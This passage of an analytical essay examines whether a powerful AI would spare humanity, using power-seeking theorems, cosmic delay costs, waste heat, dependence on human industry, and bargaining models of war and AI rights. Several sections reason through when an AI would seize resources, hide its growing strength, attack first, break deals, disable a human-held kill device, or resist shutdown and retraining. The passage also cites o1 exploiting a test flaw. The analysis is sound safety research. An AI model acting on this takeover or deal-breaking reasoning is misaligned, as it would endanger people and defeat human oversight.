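If the other regions hold only 40 zeros, the agent burns 40 bits of $h$ to turn them all into ones, and then has no reason either to burn or to keep the other 60. This fits the original result, which holds only if the other regions have at least as many zeros as $h$ has bits. The remaining bits could survive because the agent has run out of uses for more energy. No amount of extra energy elsewhere would protect them while the agent still had zeros to turn.

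Even an agent that cares about $h$ may not leave it alone. If ones in $h$ have a low weight, the agent may burn them to make ones elsewhere, and if they have a high weight, it fills $h$ with ones. The humans in $h$ are unlikely to want either outcome. The agent's preference helps them only if it is for something close to the conditions they need.

The model has other limits, some of which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. It assumes that regions are independent of one another, that the agent stands outside the world, and that the agent can find the best plan. Because only the final state counts, the agent also has no reason to take the Earth early rather than last.

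### What the theorems leave open

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) finds the result about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, since he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He disputes the step from such agents to the AI systems that people will actually build. Most agents sometimes move resources from one place to another, but a catastrophe requires an agent to take so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future, and to judge this better than holding back. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that many agents would do so.

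He also points out that nothing in the model requires the weight on region $h$ to be low. Human designers would presumably want it to be high, and if it were, the agent would move resources into the human region. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that states seek power but don't necessarily wipe out all their competitors, because they may give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

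Thorstad suggests several ways to make an agent less willing to take from one region for the sake of another. One is to bound its utility function, but the table above shows that this isn't enough for an indifferent agent, since a bounded function can keep rising forever. Another is to multiply the utility of each act by the probability that humans would judge it not to be catastrophic. If utility is proportional to resources, taking the Earth's sunlight raises it by less than one part in two billion, so a one-in-a-billion chance that humans would call the act catastrophic would be enough to prevent it. This kind of safeguard is very effective when resources are abundant, because the agent gives up so little by obeying it.

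The safeguard works only if developers can build it into the agent and it stays there. Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out the difficulty of doing this, so anyone who thinks the difficulty is serious has to argue for that separately. This is a fair criticism of the theorems as predictions about AI, but it doesn't save the abundance argument, which was meant to work even for agents that nobody had managed to make kind.

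Gallow asked what an agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found only biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or keep its options open. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. A bias against chance could lead the agent to avoid war with weaker agents, because war is unpredictable, or to eliminate them, because neighbours are unpredictable too.

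Tarsney models an agent choosing between a safe path and a risky one that might leave it more powerful. Suppose success on the risky path has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0. If the agent expects a utility of 0.2 from the safe path, it will accept up to an 80 per cent chance of failure. If it already expects 0.999, it will accept no more than a 0.1 per cent chance. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it would mean giving up a lot.

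The best case for thinking that plenty makes an agent peaceful is that an agent with a star and a modest goal already has excellent prospects, so even a small risk in attacking the Earth might deter it. But if the weaker agents can't resist at all, the risk may be too small to outweigh the slight improvement the agent still hopes for.

Tarsney also shows that agents can want different kinds of power. An agent facing ten possible outcomes might have two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first option, because ruling out the tenth guarantees a good result, while the second option gives it an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second option, which gives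 it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Agents that are easy to please care most about avoiding the few outcomes they dislike, so the ten-paperclip agent would worry more about human interference than about sunlight.

### Agents with many drives

All of these models give the agent a single utility function. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that evolved agents don't have one. Natural selection has given them many partly independent mechanisms, such as hunger, pain, fear and attachment, each of which responds to its own part of the situation. A hungry person eats without restraint, while a less hungry one remembers wanting to lose weight. Because the drives hold each other in check, people rarely take any one to an extreme. Heylighen also cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who saw achieving a goal as keeping many variables within acceptable limits. An agent that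 only wants to stay within such limits can reach a point where it doesn't want more.

Heylighen thinks large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, have absorbed a similar mixture of values from human writing. He therefore expects that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh as raw material, because nothing it has learned would make that plausible.

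Having many drives doesn't make an agent satiable, though. Heylighen himself says that natural selection gave organisms a drive to acquire as many resources as possible and keep them from rivals. He believes that AI systems lack this drive because people select them for usefulness. Yudkowsky expects that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, at least one will probably be open-ended. If 99 of the wants are fully satisfied and the last one is linear with a weight of one per cent, the Earth's sunlight still adds $4.5\times10^{-12}$ to the agent's utility. Heylighen would answer that the wants don't simply add up, because competing drives restrain the extreme one. But a drive can restrain the agent only if it conflicts with what the agent is about to do, so 99 satisfied drives that have nothing to do with the Earth would not protect the planet.

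Heylighen also argues that maximising anything in the real world is physically impossible, because there are too many possible sequences of events to examine. Even a chess game has about $4\times10^{88}$ possible sequences. Yet chess programs beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of them. Yudkowsky cites one of these programs, Stockfish, as an example of an agent that fights for every pawn without any passion for winning. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, but an agent can still recognise that sunlight is useful without finding the best possible plan.

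Yudkowsky's evidence about AI systems comes from a test of OpenAI's o1, a model released in 2024. The test required o1 to break into a piece of software, but the software had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the software itself and made it output the secret o1 was looking for. Yudkowsky argues that training AI on harder and harder problems produces this kind of tenacity. But a tenacious system can still stop when its task is done, as the chess engine Stockfish does when a game ends after competing for every pawn. The o1 case shows an AI going to unexpected lengths to finish a task, but not continuing to gather resources afterward.

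Another of his arguments doesn't depend on any particular system. If OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, its competitors would carry on, so he thinks only an international treaty could prevent someone from building an AI that always wants more. If each of ten AI systems independently had a 90 per cent chance of having only satiable goals, the chance that all ten did would be about 35 per cent. But systems that different companies train in similar ways are probably not independent, and if all ten were certain to turn out alike, the chance would be 90 per cent.

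## Delay and the period before resources are abundant

An agent that always wants more can lose time as well as energy by sparing weaker agents. If it builds more slowly to keep the Earth habitable, everything it does afterwards also happens later. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies pass permanently out of reach every year, even for a probe travelling at almost the speed of light.

### What a month's delay costs

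The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast this happens. A light signal leaving the Earth today could eventually reach any galaxy that is now within 16.5 billion light-years, and there are about 20 billion of them. The radius of this region shrinks by about one light-year a year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is

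$$3 \times \frac{1}{16.5\times10^{9}} \approx 1.8\times10^{-10},$$

which is about three galaxies. A month's delay therefore costs $1.5\times10^{-11}$ of the reachable universe, and a day's delay costs $5\times10^{-13}$. Slower probes reach far fewer galaxies, but for any speed above about 2 per cent of the speed of light the fraction lost each year is nearly the same.

These shares are tiny, but they amount to vastly more energy than the Earth needs. Ord puts the starlight of the whole reachable universe at about $4\times10^{46}$ watts. An agent that expected to collect all of it would lose as much from a delay of two thousandths of a second as from leaving the Sun alone forever. It would lose as much from leaving the Earth its sunlight as from a delay of less than a trillionth of a second. Nearly all of its loss from sparing the Earth would therefore come from the time this takes.

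Stars also burn fuel during a delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that if each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster could support ten billion people, every second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion potential lives. As a share of the total, though, the loss is again small. One year is about a five-billionth of the Sun's remaining lifetime, so a year's delay wastes about the same fraction of the Sun's remaining light as the expansion of space removes from the reachable universe in a year. If an agent could fuse the Sun's hydrogen itself, the fraction of fuel lost would be only about a fifteenth as large.

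Bostrom concluded that someone who wanted as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of over 10 million years to make human extinction or a similar disaster one percentage point less likely. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that the reachable universe takes about 50 million years to shrink by one per cent. He sees little reason to rush, since a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in five billion. The same reasoning applies to a patient superintelligence.

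Paul Christiano, replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that sparing humans would delay such an agent by "more like a month than a year". He thought people who share MIRI's expectation of abrupt AI progress should say hours or days. Redwood Research also expects a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year, and estimates that the AIs would lose far less than a billionth of their eventual resources. Ord's figures support that estimate of the loss if the delay is that short, because the reachable universe takes five and a half years to shrink by a billionth. The length of the delay is much harder to check, since it depends on how fast the agent's industry grows.

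All of this assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, but Ord warns that this isn't settled. If the acceleration stopped, a delay might not put any galaxies permanently out of reach, and a patient agent would lose mainly the fuel that burns while it waits.

### Agents in a hurry

A patient agent cares how much it gets but not when. Many agents care about both, and economists describe them with a discount factor, the weight given to a gain one period later compared with the same gain now. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the yearly factor is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. If sparing humans postpones all the agent's gains by $t$ years, it loses a share

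$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^{t}}$$

of their value, where $r$ is the discount rate. For one month at 10 per cent, that is 0.8 per cent.

| Yearly discount rate | One day's delay | One month's delay | One year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only galaxies lost) | $5\times10^{-13}$ | $1.5\times10^{-11}$ | $1.8\times10^{-10}$ |
| 0.001% | $3\times10^{-8}$ | $8\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| 1% | 0.003% | 0.08% | 1% |
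| 10% | 0.03% | 0.8% | 9% |

An agent with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year loses about 500 million times as much from a month's delay as a patient agent does. A very slight preference for human survival could easily outweigh the patient agent's loss but not the impatient one's. Redwood Research makes an exception for impatient AIs, meaning those that would lose much more than a millionth of what they value from a month's delay. An AI would lose a millionth at a discount rate of about 0.001 per cent a year, which is far below any ordinary interest rate.

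Impatience also makes distant resources nearly worthless. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a star that takes a hundred years to reach is worth less than a ten-thousandth of one the agent could use today, and other galaxies are worth practically nothing. But a Dyson swarm around the Sun that takes 31 years to build is still worth 5 per cent of one available immediately, or about 100 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. So an impatient agent still has a strong reason to build the swarm, and a much stronger reason to build it quickly.

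The agent might also value each year that humans live. That value begins immediately, whereas the swarm's output comes decades later, so discounting favours the humans, but not enough. An agent with a 10 per cent discount rate would have to value a year of human survival at about 0.04 per cent of a year of the Sun's entire output to accept a month's delay.

Redwood Research points out that impatience makes a takeover less likely. If seizing power takes years, an impatient agent gains less from it and is more likely to accept a deal that offers something now. This argument offers no reassurance about what happens after a takeover.

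### Industry on a shared planet

An agent can't use the energy of stars before collecting it. Early on, the stronger agent lives on the same planet as the weaker ones and depends on the same mines and power stations, and human needs take up a large share of the available resources. The weaker agents have to survive this period before they can benefit from abundance.

The period before resources are abundant might be short. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers. If workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times as well and twice as many people do manual work, output rises roughly tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots. By the essay's estimate, robots could double in number about once a year with present technology, whereas the world's stock of robots most recently took six years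 to double.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* instead estimates the growth rate from government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Once machines do all the labour, growth depends on how quickly factories, power stations and mines can produce copies of themselves, which can be calculated from these tables. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about the series, puts the result at roughly one doubling a year, even under heavy regulation. Both estimates assume AI that can replace human labour completely.

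Growth at that speed soon runs into a problem with heat. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out the warming by setting the power a planet receives equal to the power it radiates, which rises with the fourth power of temperature. If $q$ is the added heat as a fraction of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and 288 kelvin is its present average temperature, the warming is

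$$\Delta T = 288 \times \left[(1+q)^{1/4} - 1\right]\ \text{kelvin}.$$

The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the light that reaches it and absorbs the other $1.2\times10^{17}$ watts.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Watts | Warming | Doublings from today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017% (today) | $2\times10^{13}$ | 0.01 K | 0 |
| 1% | $1.2\times10^{15}$ | 0.7 K | 6 |
| 10% | $1.2\times10^{16}$ | 7 K | 9 |
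| 100% | $1.2\times10^{17}$ | 54 K | 12.5 |

Waste heat is small today, at about 0.04 watts per square metre against 2.7 for the human-made greenhouse effect. Balbi and Lingam find that a planet like the Earth could stay habitable for up to about a thousand years if its energy use grew by one per cent a year, but for little more than a decade if it doubled every year. The formula is simple and probably underestimates the warming. For heavily industrialised regions it gives 0.36 K, while detailed climate simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 K.

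Solar panels on the ground add less heat than reactors or fossil fuels, because they use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the surface anyway. They add heat mainly because they are darker than the surface they cover. But at 20 per cent efficiency, generating $1.2\times10^{15}$ watts would take about a fifth of the world's land, and little would grow under the panels.

An agent that kept growing would therefore have a strong reason to move its industry off the planet. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, recommend moving computing to space so that its heat never reaches the biosphere. They stress that cooling machines there isn't easy, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. At room temperature, a flat radiator gives off about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides, so each gigawatt of computing needs about a square kilometre of radiator.

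Zhu and Zhu also count the heat that launches release. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes 63 million joules, and a rocket might release twenty times that. If the kilogram supports 100 watts of computing, it takes about five months to keep as much heat off the planet as its launch released. The equipment lasts for years, so it keeps much more heat off the planet than its launch adds.

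But machines can tolerate a much hotter planet than people or crops can. An indifferent agent would stay on Earth until further growth there took more resources than growth in space, even if the planet became uncomfortable for humans first. By then the climate might be ruined. Christiano thought this danger was more important and more plausible than the danger from a Dyson swarm.

The time an agent loses by moving its growth into space early depends on how much slower industry grows there. Suppose the agent stops expanding on Earth when the heat it adds reaches one per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and does the rest of its growing in space. Growing another hundredfold takes 6.6 doublings. If each doubling takes a year on Earth and 10 per cent longer in space, the agent loses eight months. If each takes twice as long in space, it loses 6.6 years. To keep the delay under a month,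 industry in space would have to grow only about one per cent slower, unless industry in both places doubled much more often than once a year. If it doubled every week, a 10 per cent slowdown would delay the agent by less than five days.

Redwood's estimate of a month may be too low if growth is as slow as Forethought expects. A delay of 6.6 years would hardly matter to a patient agent, which would lose only about a billionth of the reachable universe, but it would nearly halve the value of everything that an agent with a 10 per cent discount rate hopes to gain.

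The agent could shorten the delay by shading the Earth. Blocking a tenth of the sunlight would offset $1.2\times10^{16}$ watts of waste heat, allowing about three more doublings on the ground, though plants would suffer somewhat. Shading can't go much further, because offsetting $1.2\times10^{17}$ watts would mean blocking all the sunlight.

### Burning the biosphere

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an agent could use living things as fuel to speed up its expansion and reach more galaxies. He says, from memory, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it.

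Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly four-fifths of it in plants, and burning plant matter releases about 40 million joules for each kilogram of carbon. Living things therefore store about $2\times10^{22}$ joules, a little more than Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimated and about as much as the Earth receives from the Sun in a day and a half. Soares's factor of ten is about right for a square metre of land, but most of the Earth is ocean, which holds very little living matter, and much of the sunlight never reaches the ground.

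The time an agent saves by burning the biosphere depends on when it does so. The biosphere's $2\times10^{22}$ joules would last about 35 years at the world's present rate of energy use, which is a large store for an agent early in its growth. But known reserves of coal, oil and gas hold roughly twice as much energy and are already concentrated in seams and wells. Once the agent uses as much power as the Earth gets from the Sun, burning the biosphere saves it a day and a half at most.

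At three galaxies a year, saving a day and a half would gain the agent about a hundredth of a galaxy. That is hundreds of millions of stars, so Soares is right that an indifferent agent would have a reason to burn the biosphere if doing so had no drawbacks. But the gain is less than a trillionth of the reachable universe and about a twentieth of what the agent would lose from a month's delay. Christiano called it a rounding error next to the time lost by keeping the climate livable, and these figures support his claim.

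### Early dependence on human industry

Burning the biosphere early would also starve the people who keep the agent's machines running. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. Its electricity comes from a grid that people operate and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, who learned it by working alongside other engineers.

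AI Impacts argues that a superintelligence that worked out how to do all of this couldn't be sure it was right without trying, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or force the necessary people to work for it, but it would need many of them, in many countries. An AI with no long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

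One reader objected that the essay never considers the problem from the perspective of an AI trying to solve it. The reader wrote that the real question is how much longer than zero days the AI would need people.

The growth rates above give a rough answer. If chips last six years and the number of robots doubles every year, robots that can do a sixty-fourth of the necessary work today could do all of it by the time the chips wear out. At the recent rate of one doubling every six years, they would need to be able to do half of it today. The agent could extend the time by running on a tenth of its chips and keeping the rest as spares. Power is more urgent, because a grid without repair crews would fail long before the chips did. Solar panels beside the data centres would help.

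However, the robots would need some of every essential skill. An agent whose robots could do 99 per cent of the jobs in a chip factory might still be unable to make a chip. This is the strongest argument that the agent would depend on people, and it gives a patient agent an excellent reason to wait. Such an agent loses less than two billionths of the reachable universe by waiting ten years, so waiting is worthwhile if it removes even a one in 500 million chance that killing people early would ruin the agent. An agent that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year loses 61 per cent of the value by waiting ten years, so it would rather act at once, even with a 60 per cent chance of destroying itself.

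Dependence protects only the people who run an agent's industry and those who feed and supply them. If they numbered 100 million, dependence would protect only about one person in eighty. Redwood Research adds that sparing people could help an AI keep human allies during the transition, which might protect a larger number.

With a doubling every year, robots could replace the last essential workers in the same decade that waste heat begins to threaten the climate. The agent would then stop needing people, and this protection would end, at about the time that keeping them alive started to slow it down.

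## The cost of taking by force and the threat from the weaker side

An agent that no longer needs people's work may still leave them alone if it would lose more than it gained by taking what they have. The "jungle" of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein is an economic model in which an agent loses nothing by taking. Everyone has a rank in strength, nobody needs to trade, and anyone can seize whatever a weaker party holds. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) put an AI into this jungle and asked when it would take everything.

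### Strength as something to buy

The AI wants to make paperclips and is stronger than any human. If it would still gain from more resources when it already had nearly all of them, the only stable outcome is that it takes everything. If its wants are limited, it stops when it has enough and people keep the rest. Technology may limit its wants at first, since paperclips need certain metals and most other materials are useless. But the AI can spend resources on research that lets it use more materials, and this is worthwhile until spending one more unit of resources makes only one more unit usable.

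Gans then drops the assumption that strength is free. Humans have strengths $s$ from 0 to 1, and a human of strength $s$ holds resources $f(s)$. The AI starts with no strength and pays $c(y)$ to reach strength $y$, which lets it rob everyone weaker than that. Its net gain is

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

If each further step in strength costs more than the last, the AI stops where $f(y) = c'(y)$, when the next stronger person owns no more than it would cost to become strong enough to rob them. Suppose everyone holds the same amount, the total is 1, and $c(y) = y^2$. The AI then stops at a strength of 0.5, having taken half of the world's resources, spent half of its takings on strength, and left the stronger half of humanity alone. If strength cost half as much, the AI would take everything.

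In this model, weaker agents survive because robbing them uses up a lot of resources relative to what they own. Having resources elsewhere doesn't change the point at which the AI stops robbing people, because what it takes and what it uses up are both amounts of resources. But it makes that point easier to reach. An AI that starts with nothing has to rob the weakest people first to build the strength to rob the next, whereas one that already owns asteroids can supply all the resources it needs at once. The model favours the AI in that it doesn't allow people to form alliances.

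### Helpers that an agent cannot control

Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with narrower goals, so to gain power it needs a helper whose goal is to gain power. Once switched on, the helper would become stronger than its maker and keep everything for itself. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would end up with none, so if it foresees this, it never switches the helper on. It still builds helpers that do research, because they don't gather power, and it gets its resources by trading. People would then be no worse off than if the AI had never existed.

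The argument depends on the helper having different goals from its maker. If an AI could copy itself, or improve itself without changing its goals, the result would not threaten it, and Gans accepts that the danger to people would return. An AI might also try giving the helper the goal of collecting resources on its behalf. Gans doubts this would work, because a helper that thinks it might be needed again has a reason to stay on and keep gathering power in case it needs more.

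In the model, the helper is certain to turn on its maker. If betrayal is only possible, the decision to build a helper depends on how much the maker already has. Suppose an AI has linear utility and would lose everything if betrayed. If a loyal helper would multiply its resources a thousandfold, the AI should build one unless the chance of betrayal is above 99.9 per cent. If the AI already has the rest of the Sun's output and would gain only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it should refuse when the chance is above about one in two billion.

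Abundance therefore makes an agent far more cautious about creating a powerful helper to take the Earth. However, an agent with a Dyson swarm would hardly need one, because the machines that run the swarm could take the Earth themselves. An AI that is still weak does need a powerful helper, and it has the most to gain from taking the risk of creating one.

### What the weaker side can bargain for

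Even when the stronger side can win a war, both sides can gain by avoiding it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides want. He imagined two parties dividing $100. Each can go to war at a cost of $20, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

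More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the stronger side wins, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be what war would cost the stronger and the weaker side, as shares of the prize. War is worth $p - c_1$ to the stronger side and $1 - p - c_2$ to the weaker. Both sides prefer peace if the stronger side's share, $x$, satisfies

$$p - c_1 < x < p + c_2.$$

Fearon assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side enjoys gambling. If the sides dislike gambling, the range is even wider.

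The weaker side can keep at most $(1-p) + c_1$, its own chance of winning plus the war's cost to its opponent. If $p = 0.999$ and $c_1 = 0.001$, that is 0.002 of the prize. If the prize is the Solar System, this is ample, because 0.2 per cent of the Sun's output is over four million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the prize is only the Earth, the same share of the land is about the size of Italy. The same share of the Earth's sunlight would be just about enough to power 8 billion people and grow their food under lamps, with almost nothing left for other living things.

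Both parts of the weaker side's share shrink as the stronger side grows. In the table, the prize is the Sun's output and the weaker side's chance of winning is set to $c_1$.

| Chance that the weaker side wins, and $c_1$ | Most it can keep | Watts | What this would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2\times10^{-3}$ | $7.6\times10^{23}$ | A plain moving hole in the swarm, 140 times over |
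| 1 in a million | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $7.6\times10^{20}$ | Full artificial daylight for the Earth, 1,500 times over |
| 1 in 10 billion | $2\times10^{-10}$ | $7.6\times10^{16}$ | Food and power for 8 billion people, 250 times over |
| 1 in 100 trillion | $2\times10^{-14}$ | $7.6\times10^{12}$ | Food and power for about 200 million people |

In the first row, humans have a one in 1,000 chance of capturing the Sun's output, which is hard to believe if they are confined to one planet. If a war would put only the Earth at stake, the weaker side can bargain only for a share of the Earth.

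War also takes energy for a limited time, whereas sparing people takes it for as long as they live. Suppose the stronger agent is certain to win, and conquering the Earth would take as much energy as the world now uses in a year. Spread over the Sun's remaining five billion years, that comes to about 4,000 watts, enough food energy for 40 people. A patient agent would give up no more than this to avoid the war. An agent that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would give up a tenth of the war's energy every year, or $2\times10^{12}$ watts. That is enough food energy for 20 billion people, but only 1/85,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. An impatient agent is less willing to accept delay, but also less willing to spend energy on a war now in return for gains later.

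Fearon points out that the costs in his model are relative to what the winner gains. If two states want little from each other, $c_1$ and $c_2$ can be large even if a war would do little damage. This doesn't help people who face an agent with a whole star, because diminishing returns lower both the cost of a small war and the value of the Earth to that agent. For the Earth to stay entirely in human hands, $c_1$ would have to be at least as large as $p$, which means the war would have to cost the agent about as much as the whole planet is worth to it. The argument for separate economies in *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* holds only if a war costs that much.

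### Why the sides might fight anyway

Two sides may fail to reach a deal even when some deals would leave both better off than fighting. If they were competing for $100, fighting would cost each of them $20, and each was sure of winning, neither would accept less than $80. Talking might not correct the mistake, because both sides have reasons to bluff and keep secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders underestimated Japan's army. Japan couldn't easily correct them, because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, an AI that showed people how it could defeat them would make it easier for them to defend themselves.

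A deal that both sides would like can also fail because one of them can't bind itself to keep it later, which is called a commitment problem. Fearon shows how this happens when one side is gaining strength. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 1 a year, and both discount the future by a factor of 0.9 a year, so the whole stream is worth 10. Humans would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 20 per cent from next year on, and a war would cost them 1.

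If humans fight now, they can expect $0.9\times10 - 1 = 8$. If they wait, the AI can offer them at most everything this year, which is worth 1. Next year a war will be worth only $0.2\times10 - 1 = 1$ to them, so the AI will need to offer them no more than 0.1 a year. Waiting is worth at most $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$, so humans do better by attacking. Both sides would prefer a permanent split that gave humans 0.85 a year, because this is worth 8.5 to humans and 1.5 to the AI, which would get less than 1 from a war. But the AI can't make a binding promise to keep giving humans this share once it is stronger.

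Fearon's general condition for the declining side to attack is

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c\,(1-\delta)^2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, $\delta$ is the discount factor and $c$ is the cost of war to the declining side, measured in the same yearly units. The example gives 0.62 on the left and 0.01 on the right. Neither side needs to be hostile or to misunderstand the other. The declining side attacks because it expects a much worse peace later, even if it doesn't expect a later attack. An AI that expects this has a reason to hide its growing strength or attack first.

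A large advantage to attacking first can cause the same trouble without any change in strength. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40 per cent chance if humans attack first, and each side's losses from war equal 0.2 of the prize. To stay peaceful, the AI needs a share of at least $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, and humans need at least $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. These shares add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so no division would keep both sides peaceful.

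Commitment problems also arise when two sides bargain over something that would make its owner stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands, partly because its leaders thought Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. People bargaining with an AI over chips and power stations would face the same problem. Powell (2006) argues that one mechanism underlies all three causes of commitment problems: growing strength, the advantage of attacking first, and bargaining over sources of future strength.

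The rising side can sometimes solve the problem by giving up some of its new strength. For example, an AI could let people keep a device that would destroy its data centres if it broke the deal. That would raise $c_1$ for as long as the device worked, but a growing AI might learn to disable it or move its equipment out of reach. Once the AI is overwhelmingly stronger, humans have nothing to gain by attacking, so the AI no longer needs to offer them anything to keep them from doing so.

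### Settling with an AI on a crowded planet

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, expects an AI with different goals from ours to negotiate rather than fight. He says wars between rational parties usually result from uncertainty about strength, commitment problems or prizes that can't be divided. He sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and AI. If AI transforms the economy this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent. He also thinks people might do well with a very small share of future resources.

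A critic replied that even if Barnett is right about negotiation, the settlement could leave people much worse off than they are now, because a rational AI wouldn't give them more than it would lose by exterminating them. That loss, $c_1$ in Fearon's model, could be much less than people need to live. Even if everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, housing them would take roughly a twentieth of the world's land, and farming now uses about a third. The critic doubted that people could raise the AI's losses enough by threatening to destroy resources, because even all the world's nuclear weapons might not do enough damage to an AI with widely scattered equipment.

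The critic's objection is strongest while the AI is still growing, because the Earth is then nearly all there is to divide. With the figures used earlier, people could keep at most 0.2 per cent of the land, less than a twentieth of what they would need at Bangladesh's density. The same percentage of the Solar System would be more than enough. People could therefore offer to give up some of the Earth now, when the AI needs it most, in return for a small share of the Solar System later. But a rational AI that was indifferent to people would break this deal, because by the time it had to hand over their share, it would be too strong for anyone to force it to.

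Barnett's view is therefore most plausible if something makes promises binding, such as courts that an AI needs for other reasons, or if the AI gives some weight to keeping its word. Otherwise, people can bargain only for what they can make difficult or damaging for the AI to take at the time. A settlement that kept a small part of humanity alive would still count as coexistence, but the critic thought this was a poor reason to hurry to build powerful AI.

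### Legal rights that make trade possible

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) propose a way to make promises binding. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and an AI that knows this has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the result with invented payoffs. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

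Simply giving AIs a right not to be deleted might not help. For an AI to work peacefully for its owners, it must get more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. The owners must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Both are possible with the original payoffs, where a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not if it were worth 3,999. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because after an attack there might be no courts left, or nobody left to sue.

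Salib and Goldstein suggest letting AIs own property, make ordinary contracts and sue for damage. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and courts could enforce such deals because the stakes in each would be small. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 that either side could get by attacking. In the resulting game, each side does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack.

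The more the trade is worth, the less sure each side must be that the other will not attack. If all future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the chance of the other side attacking is below 83 per cent. If it is worth 5,100, the chance must be below 9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would help by showing them that humans intend to trade. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, similarly describes secure property as a convention that people follow because others do, whatever the balance of hard power.

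The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for $\delta$ times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an agent could discount the future by up to about 24 per cent a year and still prefer trading. With one trade a year, the limit is 0.06 per cent a year.

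The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, whatever it has already earned from trading. If it could keep its earnings, it would attack as soon as fewer than 1,667 trades remained. The other side would know this and attack earlier, giving the first side a reason to attack earlier still, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade keeps the peace only if the number of trades isn't fixed in advance. If both sides can foresee when people will have nothing left to sell, the peace may fail long before then.

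Fearon says that repeated dealings can't help his gunslingers, because a player who is killed can't punish the killer later. This doesn't conflict with Salib and Goldstein's analysis, because Fearon's gunslingers would prefer a safe killing to peace, whereas Salib and Goldstein's traders earn more by keeping the other side alive. The outcome depends on whether the weaker side is worth more as a trading partner than as a source of plunder.

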